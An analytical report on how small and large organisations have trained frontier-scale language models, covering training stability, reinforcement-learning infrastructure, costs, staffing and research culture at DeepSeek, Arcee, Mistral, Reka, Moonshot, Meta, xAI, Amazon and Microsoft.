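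Low-precision training stores numbers with fewer digits, which makes chips faster but adds rounding errors that can build up unnoticed and destabilise a run much later. Someone on the team has to know which calculations tolerate rounding. Reflection used 16-bit numbers for most of Beam but kept 32 bits for the router and for the running total that passes from layer to layer. The choice of remedy also matters. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* compared interventions applied at the same moment in two small runs that were about to collapse. Limiting the query and key weights rescued both runs, while adjusting a later stage of the attention calculation rescued neither.

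Large-scale reinforcement learning changes the work most. Reflection ran it for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, that is about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as Beam's pretraining used. For each chip that updated the model, four or five others generated attempts at tasks. Up to 110,000 attempts ran at once, in practice environments spread over more than 20 clusters.

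Engineers who have dealt with loss spikes in pretraining may never have built a system for reinforcement learning. The skills needed are closer to those of a large cloud provider, which has to start, isolate and replace many thousands of small programs. The chips that generate text and those that update the model must also calculate nearly the same probabilities. To reduce the mismatch, Reflection switched the model's last layer to 32-bit numbers for reinforcement learning, although 16-bit numbers had been enough for pretraining. A country that hires only people with pretraining experience may therefore be short of skills for reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the most chips.

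### Which runs get written up

Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the important decisions in a training run never reach the final paper. His employer, Hugging Face, published its playbook partly to fill that gap. Each such account makes some private know-how public, so a team starting today can read about QK-Norm, QK-Clip and the random-seed error before launching a run.

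The public record of training runs is also becoming much more detailed. The K2-Horizon developers released their training code, the logs of 58 runs and 380 checkpoints. Marin lists its experiments with a short conclusion for each. *ArchSpace* (2026) sets up a shared, reviewed record of how new model designs perform in tests. Each design has to beat a baseline at five levels of compute and then in a 1-billion-parameter model trained for longer.

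But these accounts, like the statistics on released models, leave out failed projects, because teams that give up rarely publish a retrospective. The leading American companies say almost nothing about their largest runs. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of a 10^27 FLOP run, and bigger runs may have problems that no one has described publicly.

Retrospectives may also make the work look harder than it is, because problems are more interesting to write about than uneventful months. After its third start, SmolLM3 trained with little trouble apart from failed machines. Marin's team trained its 32-billion-parameter model while working mostly on other projects, according to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025).

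Marin's spikes are the best reason to doubt that reading is enough. The engineers knew about QK-Norm but thought, from their experience with other models, that they could do without it. A new team could get some practice from the K2-Horizon logs by deciding at each spike whether to roll back and how far, then checking what the engineers did. This would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't prepare the team for errors in its own code.

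## Small teams that trained large models

Several companies have trained large models with a small fraction of the staff and chips that OpenAI or Google has. Governments find these cases encouraging, since almost any country could hire a team of 30 or even 200 people. But the published headcounts and costs leave out a lot, including chips the companies already had and specialists who worked for other firms.

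### DeepSeek's people and chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, one of the fund's founders, set up DeepSeek in 2023. By then High-Flyer had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, acquired before American export restrictions took effect, according to Heise's *DeepSeek*. DeepSeek therefore started with a large cluster and colleagues who knew how to run one.

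The technical report on V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024, credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Few of the researchers had worked at a leading foreign laboratory. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that he mostly hired recent graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities and cared more about ability than experience. They gained experience quickly, since V3 was DeepSeek's third large general model in 13 months, after a 67-billion-parameter model in November 2023 and the 236-billion-parameter V2 in May 2024.

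In the same interview, Liang described a company with little hierarchy. Researchers choose their own problems, and anyone with an idea can use the training cluster without approval. If the idea looks promising, the company assigns more people to it. His example was multi-head latent attention, which began as one young researcher's personal interest and took a team several months to develop. With ordinary attention, a model keeps keys and values in memory for all the text it has read. The new design compresses them, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic when the text is long.

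Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes ablations from the V2 paper in which this design clearly beat two common alternatives. Epoch AI isn't sure how far to trust those results but thinks the design may have contributed to V3's quality.

Liang was also recruiting, so his description may be flattering. This open-access policy only works if the company has more chips than its planned runs need. A government that copied the flat hierarchy but reserved its whole cluster for one national model wouldn't get the same benefit.

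### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* gives the total as 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek calculated the cost as $5,576,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

That figure leaves out earlier research and ablations, as DeepSeek's paper states, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes the paper's caveat in a correction. The figure also leaves out salaries and the work of assembling 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which DeepSeek describes only as diverse and high-quality.

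If V3's final training run took about 10–12% of R&D compute, as final runs did at OpenAI and Zhipu AI, the whole project used roughly $45–58 million of compute at DeepSeek's rental price.

Estimates of DeepSeek's total computing resources are much larger. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. It says the company has access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and has ordered many more H20s, a weaker chip made for China. TechSpot, citing the same analysts, gives a total of about 50,000 chips of that generation, and Heise reaches 60,000 by adding the older A100s.

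These are outside estimates, and none of them is the cost of V3. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for trading, serving customers and research. But even 20,000 chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used only 1.6% of that.

$5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run with a finished recipe. A country without the recipe should budget for at least ten times as much compute, and for the staff to use it.

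V3 was impressive for its budget, but it wasn't at the frontier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, but V3's scores were indeed closest to those of models from mid-2024. DeepSeek caught up faster in reasoning, releasing R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

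### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek took 16 months to produce V4, a full successor to V3. *Indexing the Unreadable* (2026), a paper on software search that uses V4 in its tests, dates the release to April 2026 and gives the sizes of both versions. The smaller has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token, and the larger has 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active. The larger version has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3 but only a third more active ones. If DeepSeek trained it on at least as many tokens as V3, pretraining took at least 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

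V3 had trained without a single rollback, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability in training V4 and two remedies that the engineers found by experiment. Normally the router and the rest of the network update in step. The first remedy separates the two by computing the router's choices in advance. This adds about 20% to training time while switched on, so the engineers used it only when needed. The second remedy caps extreme values inside the network, for example by limiting one set of signals to between −10 and 10.

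A newcomer that copies V3's published design therefore gets the benefit of its smooth run, but probably only at about V3's size.

Moonshot has since overtaken DeepSeek as the leading developer of open-weight models.

### Arcee's bet

Arcee AI is a better test for a country without an AI industry, because it had neither a hedge fund nor a large cluster. Mark McQuade, formerly of Hugging Face, co-founded the company in San Francisco in 2023 to adapt other developers' open-weight models for business customers. It did this work on 64 H100 chips. McQuade decided to train models from scratch after Meta retreated from open-weight models, because many of his American customers refused to use Chinese models.

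Arcee had about 30 employees. Its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, said in a January 2026 Interconnects interview, *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, that 13 of them worked on the model every day. The company stopped most of its customer work because the people doing it also had to work on the model.

In its release post, Arcee admitted that it had "never pretrained anything remotely like this before", but it had worked up to a model of this size in steps. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* describes a first model with 4.5 billion parameters as a test of whether the company could pretrain at all. Two mixture-of-experts models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, came next.

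| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-4.5B | 4.5 billion (all) | 8 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion (1 billion) | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion (3 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Trinity Large took only about six times as much compute as AFM-4.5B. Total parameters grew more, rising 15-fold from Trinity Mini to Trinity Large, and the problems came with that increase.

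Arcee rented 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips for the final run. Pretraining took 33 days, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site retelling a Wall Street Journal report.

### One run or four models

Sources disagree about what Arcee's $20 million covered. VentureBeat reports it as the cost of the single 33-day run, while Garfinkle (2026), in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*, reports it as the cost of four models. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, cites the company as saying it spent about $20 million on its entire 2025 lineup, including compute, salaries, data and operations. In its release post, Arcee also gives $20 million as the all-in cost of four models.

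Rental prices support the broader reading, that the $20 million covered more than this run. The run used 2,048 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. If it alone had cost $20 million, Arcee would have paid over $12 per chip-hour, far more than such chips usually cost to rent. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the run cost about $8 million. Nano and Mini took at most 920,000 hours on older chips, or about $1.8 million at $2 an hour. That leaves about $10 million for everything else, such as salaries, data and failed attempts.

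The sum was small for the industry, but it was 65–70% of the $30 million McQuade had in the bank, so Arcee could not have afforded a second attempt.

### The partners

DatologyAI curated all the pretraining data. The synthetic text it generated included about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The later technical report itemises these figures, so its total of just over 8 trillion is more reliable than the rounder 10 trillion in the manifesto, which came out while Trinity Large was still training. DatologyAI generated the text on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s, as many chips as the training run used, though the H100s were older and ran for less time.

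Prime Intellect, an American company that rents out computing power and trains models itself, managed the clusters. Its staff helped Arcee expand its training system from 512 chips to 2,048, and its software ran the reinforcement learning. Atkins described DatologyAI as almost an extension of his research team.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* lists 29 contributors from Arcee, 7 from Prime Intellect and 30 from DatologyAI, and its first two authors are Prime Intellect engineers. More than half of the contributors therefore came from outside Arcee, a company of 30 people that usually gets the credit for the model, though some contributors may have done little of the work.

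Arcee also relied heavily on free software and published research. It adapted a public training program, used Microsoft's public code for the Muon optimiser and took its method for balancing experts from DeepSeek. Atkins's team spent about two months choosing a design, mainly by looking for methods that a reputable laboratory had already used. It chose Muon partly because Moonshot had just trained Kimi K2 with it.

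### Ten bad days

All three Trinity models finished training without a loss spike, but Trinity Large's first runs failed. For roughly the first trillion tokens, the curves looked like those of Mini and Nano. Then the router began sending too many tokens to a few experts, other experts collapsed, and the loss stopped falling. According to Atkins, the first ten days were unstable.

The engineers tried three targeted fixes, including a lower learning rate. Each helped for a while before the same problem returned. With little time left on the cluster, they made six changes at once.

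The most original change was to the way the training program balances the experts. Each expert has a bias, a number that makes the router more or less likely to choose it. DeepSeek's method lowers an overloaded expert's bias by a fixed amount after every step and raises an underloaded expert's by the same amount. The bias therefore never settles, because even a slightly overloaded expert gets a full-sized correction. Arcee made the correction depend on the size of the error:

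v = (n̄ − n)/n̄

Δb = λ tanh(κv)

Here n is the number of tokens the expert received, n̄ is the average over all experts, and Δb is the change in bias. Arcee set λ to 0.0005 and κ to 2. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no correction can exceed λ. An expert that received twice the average has v = −1 and gets 96% of the maximum correction, while one that received 10% more than the average has v = −0.1 and gets 20%. The program also averages each correction with earlier ones to smooth out chance variation.

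The engineers also went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and increased the number of initial layers without experts from three to six. They stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents in the same training sequence and added a small penalty for uneven use of experts within a sequence. The sixth change, a penalty on large output scores, did nothing at first because a bug had set its strength to zero, which the engineers noticed only when the scores kept growing. Following Marin's example, they introduced the penalty mid-run, at a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilised training.

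The run then stayed stable, but nobody knows which change stabilized it because Arcee had no time for ablations. For its next model, the company must either keep all the changes, including the slower arithmetic, or run the tests it skipped.

The engineers also dealt with smaller problems. Early versions of the training software didn't fully support the B300, and later ones ran slowly on it, so they searched through the versions until they found one that worked. A rule for splitting numbers into tokens took minutes on texts with very long strings of digits. They also worried that long documents stayed in consecutive batches for too long. Before the last phase of pretraining, they installed a new program that mixed documents more thoroughly, and the variation in loss from step to step fell 2.4-fold.

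Inexperience probably also slowed Arcee's training. By the 6ND formula, each of its B300 chips performed about 2.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. DeepSeek got about 3.3 × 10^14 from each H800, although VentureBeat describes the B300 as twice as fast as the previous generation. Relative to what the hardware could do, DeepSeek got nearly three times as much from its chips. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Arcee, because DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic on chips with mature software, and a model as sparse as Trinity Large is hard to run efficiently. If the 33 days include the failed starts, Arcee's final run was also faster than this estimate.

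### How good Trinity Large was

Arcee designed its base model to match Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from July 2025, and came close by January 2026. The first public version received only light post-training because pretraining had taken most of the cluster time. It scored 24% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. Trinity-Large-Thinking, a version with much more post-training released that spring, scored 96%. Arcee had specialised in post-training before 2025, and that experience helped greatly once it had a strong base model.

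The new version still trailed the leaders on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it scored 63.2%, against 75.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google had reported 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so Trinity was about a year behind the leaders on this test. On PinchBench, a test of agents, Trinity almost matched Opus 4.6, scoring 91.9 to its 93.3.

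Demand was strong for a time. The early version processed 3.37 trillion tokens in two months on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and became the most-used American open model there. The token count comes from NVIDIA, which sold the chips. VentureBeat reported that some early users found this version underwhelming as an agent.

Arcee then struggled to raise money. Ifeng quotes McQuade as saying nearly every top venture capital firm turned him down. One of Arcee's investors said other investors feared for their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 the company raised at least $150 million, according to Garfinkle's source, at a valuation of $1 billion before the new money. McQuade names GLM Flash, one of Zhipu AI's smaller models, as his target, so even with that money the company isn't trying to reach the frontier.

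### Mistral, Reka and Moonshot

Mistral's founders had already trained large models at other companies. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had worked on an influential study of how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. The October 2023 paper on Mistral 7B, the company's first model, has 18 authors, 4 of whom were also among the 14 on Meta's original Llama paper. Mistral had raised €105 million before it released anything. It trained on rented chips and on Leonardo, a public European supercomputer in Italy, and gave few details of its data or costs.

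Mistral 7B outperformed Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model almost twice its size, but it was never a frontier model. Mistral matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch. The company is no longer small. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 H200 chips. A month later, Lambert said in the Arcee interview that the model's download figures were surprisingly poor, though he suspected that people might be using another version.

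Reka had roughly two dozen people when it released its largest model, Core, in April 2024. Its founders came from DeepMind, Google Brain and Meta. At its peak the company had about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s. It trained on public and licensed data. Core scored 83% on MMLU, compared with 86% for GPT-4, which was then 13 months old.

Yi Tay, a Reka co-founder who had worked at Google Brain, wrote in a 2024 essay that the quality of rented clusters varied enormously and that some failed every few hours. Reka had enough compute for very few ablations, so the team changed many things at once and relied on instinct. Arcee later did the same in an emergency, but Tay could draw on years of large training runs at Google. His essay is the clearest testimony that experience can replace compute for experiments, though he is one person describing his own success. Tay returned to Google later that year.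 By mid-2025 Reka was concentrating on smaller models, and investors including Nvidia valued it at over $1 billion.

Of the three, Moonshot has been the most successful at closing the gap. Yang Zhilin, who founded it in 2023, had done research at Google Brain and Meta during his doctorate in the United States, and another co-founder had worked at both companies. By the time it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot had raised more than $1 billion and employed a few hundred people. It trained the trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens, using an undisclosed number of H800s. By the 6ND formula, that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than V3. Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed three months earlier. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about two months behind the best closed models when it came out in November 2026.

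### Five successes and an unknown number of failures

The lags in the table come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Model | People | Earlier experience | Chips | Published cost | Data | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2023 | 18 authors | Meta, DeepMind | Rented chips and a public supercomputer | None | Undisclosed | Over 10 months |
| Reka Core, 2024 | About two dozen | DeepMind, Google Brain, Meta | Up to 5,000 | None | Public and licensed | Over 13 months |
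| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | About 200 | Two earlier large models | 2,048, from a much larger stock | $5.6 million, final training only | 14.8 trillion tokens, origin undisclosed | 7 to 10 months |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | A few hundred | Google Brain, Meta | Undisclosed | None | 15.5 trillion tokens | 3 months, coding |
| Trinity Large, 2026 | About 30, plus partners | Post-training, three smaller models | 2,048 | About $20 million, four models | DatologyAI | 1 year, coding (Thinking version) |

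None of these teams began as novices with a new cluster. Mistral, Reka and Moonshot had founders who had learned at the largest companies, and Arcee had expert partners. DeepSeek comes closest to an exception, because it succeeded mainly with young researchers who had trained in China. But they had thousands of chips to practise on, and the team had already built two large models. This suggests that a country can train its own experts if it gives them enough compute and time.

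The cases can't show that talent matters more than chips, because every team had plenty of both by a newcomer's standards, and there is no matching group of weak teams with 2,048 chips for comparison. Arcee's budget does suggest that expertise was harder for it to obtain than chips. It could rent a sufficient cluster for perhaps $8 million, but it needed two specialist companies to use it well.

A bigger problem is that the table, like the training records, leaves out failures. If 50 similar teams had tried and only these five had succeeded, the table would look the same, but a new team's chance would be only one in ten. The number of attempts is unknown. Even some teams with famous founders gave up. Adept, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google, lost most of its leadership to Amazon in 2024. Inflection, led by a DeepMind co-founder, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in the same month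 that it released a model close to GPT-4. Inflection had the skill to train a model, but it didn't find a business that could pay for the next one.

The compute figures also limit what these cases can show about the frontier. V3 used about a twelfth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1, and Trinity Large used a much smaller share of the compute in the largest runs of late 2026. Moonshot has come nearest to the leaders, but only after several generations of models and with far more money than Arcee. A government that copies Arcee can reasonably hope for a useful model about a year behind the best. It would also depend on very few people. Arcee would lose almost a third of its team if four of its 13 model builders left, and it also relied on know-how that belongs to DatologyAI and Prime Intellect.

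## Companies with ample compute and weaker models: the role of research culture

Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft have had far more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot, yet each has at some point released weaker models than those two companies did. People in the industry often blame research culture, but the term is so vague that it can be applied to any failure after the fact. It is more useful when defined by practices that an outsider could in principle check: who may start an experiment, how the company divides its compute, whether researchers hear about each other's failed experiments, how teams combine their work in one training run, and how long people stay.

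If a company divides 100,000 experiment chips among 1,000 researchers, each has 100 chips, and a 10^22 FLOP test runs for about three days at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. If it divides them among 50 researchers, the same test takes three and a half hours. The smaller group tests fewer ideas at once but learns much sooner whether each one works.

Combining the work of many teams is hard to organise. If ten teams each propose one change to a model, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. No company can train them all, so somebody has to pick a few to test. Some changes that help on their own make the model worse when combined, so that person also has to reject changes that colleagues have spent months on.

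### Why Llama 4 disappointed

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it has not released. The reception was mixed. According to VentureBeat, the former Meta researcher Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had used several specialised versions to inflate its benchmark scores.

The two released models did not take unusual amounts of compute to train. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on 22 trillion. Each has 17 billion active parameters, so the 6ND approximation implies training compute of 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Maverick took about a third less than DeepSeek-V3. Most of Meta's extra compute went into Behemoth, which took an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 times as much as V3, according to a comment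 on *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*.

In *Meta Superintelligence* (July 2025), Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, outside analysts at SemiAnalysis, explained what they believed had gone wrong with Behemoth. Meta has not confirmed their account.

One problem was chunked attention, which saves memory by cutting text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a token can use only earlier tokens from its own block, so a model working through a long problem loses direct access to its earlier steps each time it enters a new block. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have exposed this.

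Another was the router. Meta began by reversing the usual arrangement with expert choice routing, in which each expert picks its preferred tokens from the batch:

N = KT/E

In a batch of 128,000 tokens, with 16 experts and an average of one expert per token, every expert picks exactly 8,000 tokens, so no chip delays the others. But a model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves the experts with far fewer tokens to choose from than they had in training. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the training run, and Patel and colleagues believe the result was clearly worse than a model trained that way from the start.

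Meta also switched data mid-run, from public sources such as Common Crawl to pages from its own crawler. The team had never tested its cleaning and deduplication at that scale and struggled with both. It also adopted some design choices without proper ablations. Groups pursued rival research directions, and no leader chose between them.

Other reports support parts of this account. According to a press report quoted by Siegler, some staff wanted Llama 4 to keep a dense design, in which every token uses all the parameters. Meta chose a mixture of experts partly because of DeepSeek's success. Wolfe, in *Llama 4*, quotes Meta's statement that the Llama 4 models were its first to use a mixture of experts.

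In a September 2026 interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, blamed the way he had organised the work. According to *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese report on the interview by 龙玥 (Long Yue), he said he had built the team like those behind Instagram's recommendations and Meta's advertising, with hundreds of people or more working in parallel. He now thinks a language model needs a small team that works closely together. The contrast is plausible because engineers can try a change to a recommendation system on live users and remove it if it fails, while a pretraining run combines everyone's changes in a single process that lasts months.

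Still, Llama 3 came from much the same organisation and led the open-weight models of 2024. Its conventional dense design may have limited the damage from poor coordination. Leading companies also make serious mistakes. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was getting better at generalising, then discovered partway through training that the model had memorised passages in the company's private test code that were copied from public sources.

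### What changed besides the staff

Zuckerberg began rebuilding within weeks. He recalled calling Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, in April 2025 (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Two days later, Wang sent him a memo that recommended fewer but better people and a willingness to start from scratch. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put Wang in charge of a new laboratory. By the end of June, it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI.

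That September, Zuckerberg described the new practices in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole project in their heads, few layers of management, more compute per researcher than any rival, and no deadlines. The lab has since grown. In Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of a podcast interview, Wang compares research to digging for diamonds, because a few finds matter far more than the rest. He also says over 200 researchers report directly to him. Meeting each for half an hour a week would take over 100 hours a week, so they must either direct themselves or follow informal leaders.

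Less flattering reports come from people who had left Meta or were unhappy there. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* describes recruits frustrated by bureaucracy and by competition for compute that Meta had promised them. One source said Zuckerberg was pressing the team to move faster, which is hard to reconcile with the team having no deadlines. Meta dismissed the report of tension over timing and said it believed the laboratory had the most compute per researcher in the industry.

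Meta's compute grew at the same time. Before the rebuilding, Meta was short of chips per researcher, according to Patel and colleagues, and most of its capital spending went to its core business. This weakens the common view that Meta lacked only know-how. Its capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and Witman reports that Meta expects to spend $130–145 billion in 2026. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said the company committed perhaps $100–200 billion in late 2025, before anyone had seen the new models.

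Meta's supply of data changed even more. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) reports that about 3,000 engineers now build reinforcement learning tasks full-time. Meta also records employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, which helps the engineers make the tasks realistic and write the rules for grading them.

Kan and colleagues say that Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, expects a software engineer to make one good task a week. At that rate, 3,000 engineers would make 156,000 tasks a year. Leading developers pay at least $5,000 for a decent coding task, so buying that many would cost roughly $780 million.

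| | Llama 4 | Muse models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | Hundreds or more in parallel | A few dozen at first, later over 200 |
| Meta's capital spending | $72.2 billion in 2025 | $130–145 billion expected |
| Active parameters | 17 billion (Maverick) | 42 billion (Muse Spark Open) |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | No comparable internal unit reported | About 3,000 engineers |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026) gives the newer model's parameter count. Training that model would take two and a half times as much compute as training Maverick on the same number of tokens.

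### Better models without a clear cause

The rebuilt laboratory took about ten months to release a model and longer to release a competitive one.

| Date | Model | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Behind DeepSeek |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Roughly level with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 |
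| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Third on a general index |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | 44 on the revised index, where the leader had 58 |

SemiAnalysis made the first three judgements, and based the July one on a brief trial by its staff. The September ranking, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), is for a version that only selected partners could use. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the index, replaced several of the index's tests in October, so earlier and later scores can't be compared.

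When the new index came out, Meta had recovered a great deal of ground but was still behind Moonshot, a Chinese company with far fewer chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, while Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder, at $6.95 per task. Google's best model scored 50, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. A stronger version of Meta's model, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the nine tests, but no Meta model scored above 50 overall at the time.

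The best evidence that know-how contributed comes from the first Muse release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months of work on the model's design, optimiser and data selection. Meta fitted a scaling curve to a series of small models and concluded that the new recipe can match Maverick's capability with less than a tenth of the compute. A bigger final run can't explain a gain in compute efficiency, though more compute for experiments could have helped the team find it.

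The tenfold gain is less impressive compared with progress elsewhere. Maverick and Muse Spark came out a year apart. If shared progress accounted for a 3.4-fold gain over that year, the rate Mertens and colleagues estimated, then Meta's own work accounted for roughly a threefold gain, some of which probably came from catching up on published methods. A tenfold difference is also well within the spread Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer. Meta also made the measurement itself, using Maverick as the baseline, a model it had good reason to distance itself from.

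Scale explains part of the later improvement. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the new models do better on unfamiliar tasks than would be expected from the earlier Muse models, and attributes this to larger and stronger base models. Meta trained them at Prometheus, a new site in Ohio. Kan and colleagues describe its 27 data centres as a single training cluster.

The timing fits the explanation that new staff first fixed the training recipe and more chips then helped it produce results, but it fits other explanations nearly as well. The engineers who wrote tasks might have mattered more than the famous recruits, or the old team might have recovered on its own with a second attempt at a mixture-of-experts model and twice the budget.

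Morale isn't closely tied to the results either. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, June 2026) described open revolt in a 6,500-person unit that had drafted engineers into data work. Meta's technology chief called the reorganisation "atrocious". Muse Spark 1.3 reached third place less than three months later. Discontent in a large supporting unit may do little harm to a model if the core team works well, or its effects may take longer to appear.

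### xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, shows how far a very large cluster can take a small, new team. By its own account, it installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It released Grok 3, then one of the strongest models available, in February 2025. Its founders included researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, so the company was new but its core staff were not.

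Sources disagree about how well xAI used its chips. Epoch AI guesses that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Grok 4 used an estimated 90 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the half-year of shared progress between them would account for less than a twofold difference. Kimi K2.5 may have also benefited from training on the outputs of stronger models. But in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, xAI had the highest efficiency of the larger developers. Their data end before Grok 4, and both comparisons rely on outside estimates of xAI's compute.

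xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, has since become a large supplier of compute to its rivals. Kan and colleagues put its sales to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Those companies evidently expect to earn more from the chips than they pay. This suggests that SpaceXAI has more compute than its own researchers can use as profitably, although it may simply want the income.

Amazon started late and improved. Its Titan models attracted little attention in 2023, the stronger Nova family followed in December 2024, and by December 2026 Ergo trailed the best closed models by about six months. Over the same period Amazon hired most of Adept's leaders and kept building data centres, so the effect of culture is no easier to isolate in its case than in Meta's.

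Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's intellectual property, but Kan and colleagues think it failed to do so effectively. That would support the view that documents and weights are of limited use without a team that has trained similar models. However, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted its own work on the most advanced AI until a new agreement in October 2025, and it had little commercial reason to duplicate a partner's models.

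Epoch AI suggests that plentiful chips may also make developers more cautious. A failed experiment costs more when the run is larger, so developers with ample compute may prefer proven recipes, while those with less have to try riskier methods that save compute. Arcee's Lucas Atkins similarly told VentureBeat that a team with an unlimited budget doesn't have to engineer its way out of problems. Behemoth doesn't fit the suggestion that developers with ample compute prefer proven recipes, because Meta put several poorly tested choices into its largest run. It fits Atkins's remark better, though he was describing the strengths of his own small company.

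### Ordinary research and building a model

Ross Taylor, who worked on language models at Meta before founding the start-up General Reasoning, argued in June 2026 that building a language model differs from ordinary AI research. He thinks a new team needs a core of people who have done it before.

Publishing research and training a large model differ largely in what counts as success. A researcher can publish a paper by showing that one new idea beats a baseline, while a team training a large model has to make many ideas work together, most of them other people's, and must drop a clever one if it gains too little or endangers the run. Much of the team's remaining work is reading data, checking tests and finding software bugs, which rarely leads to a publication. Excellent researchers may therefore be new to this work.

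Behemoth both supports and complicates Taylor's argument. The reported faults, such as missing ablations and untested data cleaning, are the kind that experienced model builders try to prevent. Meta had trained three generations of Llama, so it should have had such people, but many had left. Business Insider counted only three of the first Llama paper's 14 authors still at the company in May 2025. Some of the others left before Llama 3 succeeded, so their departures can't fully explain Behemoth's faults.

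DeepSeek's young team is the main counterexample to Taylor's claim, but DeepSeek and Arcee had both practised on their own earlier models. A weaker version of the claim therefore fits the evidence better, namely that a team needs experience building models before its most expensive run but can get it from its own smaller runs.

A government that staffs a new laboratory from university departments will mostly get people trained in ordinary research. It could hire a few experienced model builders to lead them, or plan for several models of increasing size and expect the first to be mediocre. Either way, someone needs the authority to keep a colleague's work out of the final training run. The laboratory also has to promote people who find faults and report failed experiments, which is difficult where careers depend on publications.

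## South Korea's contest between state-supported teams

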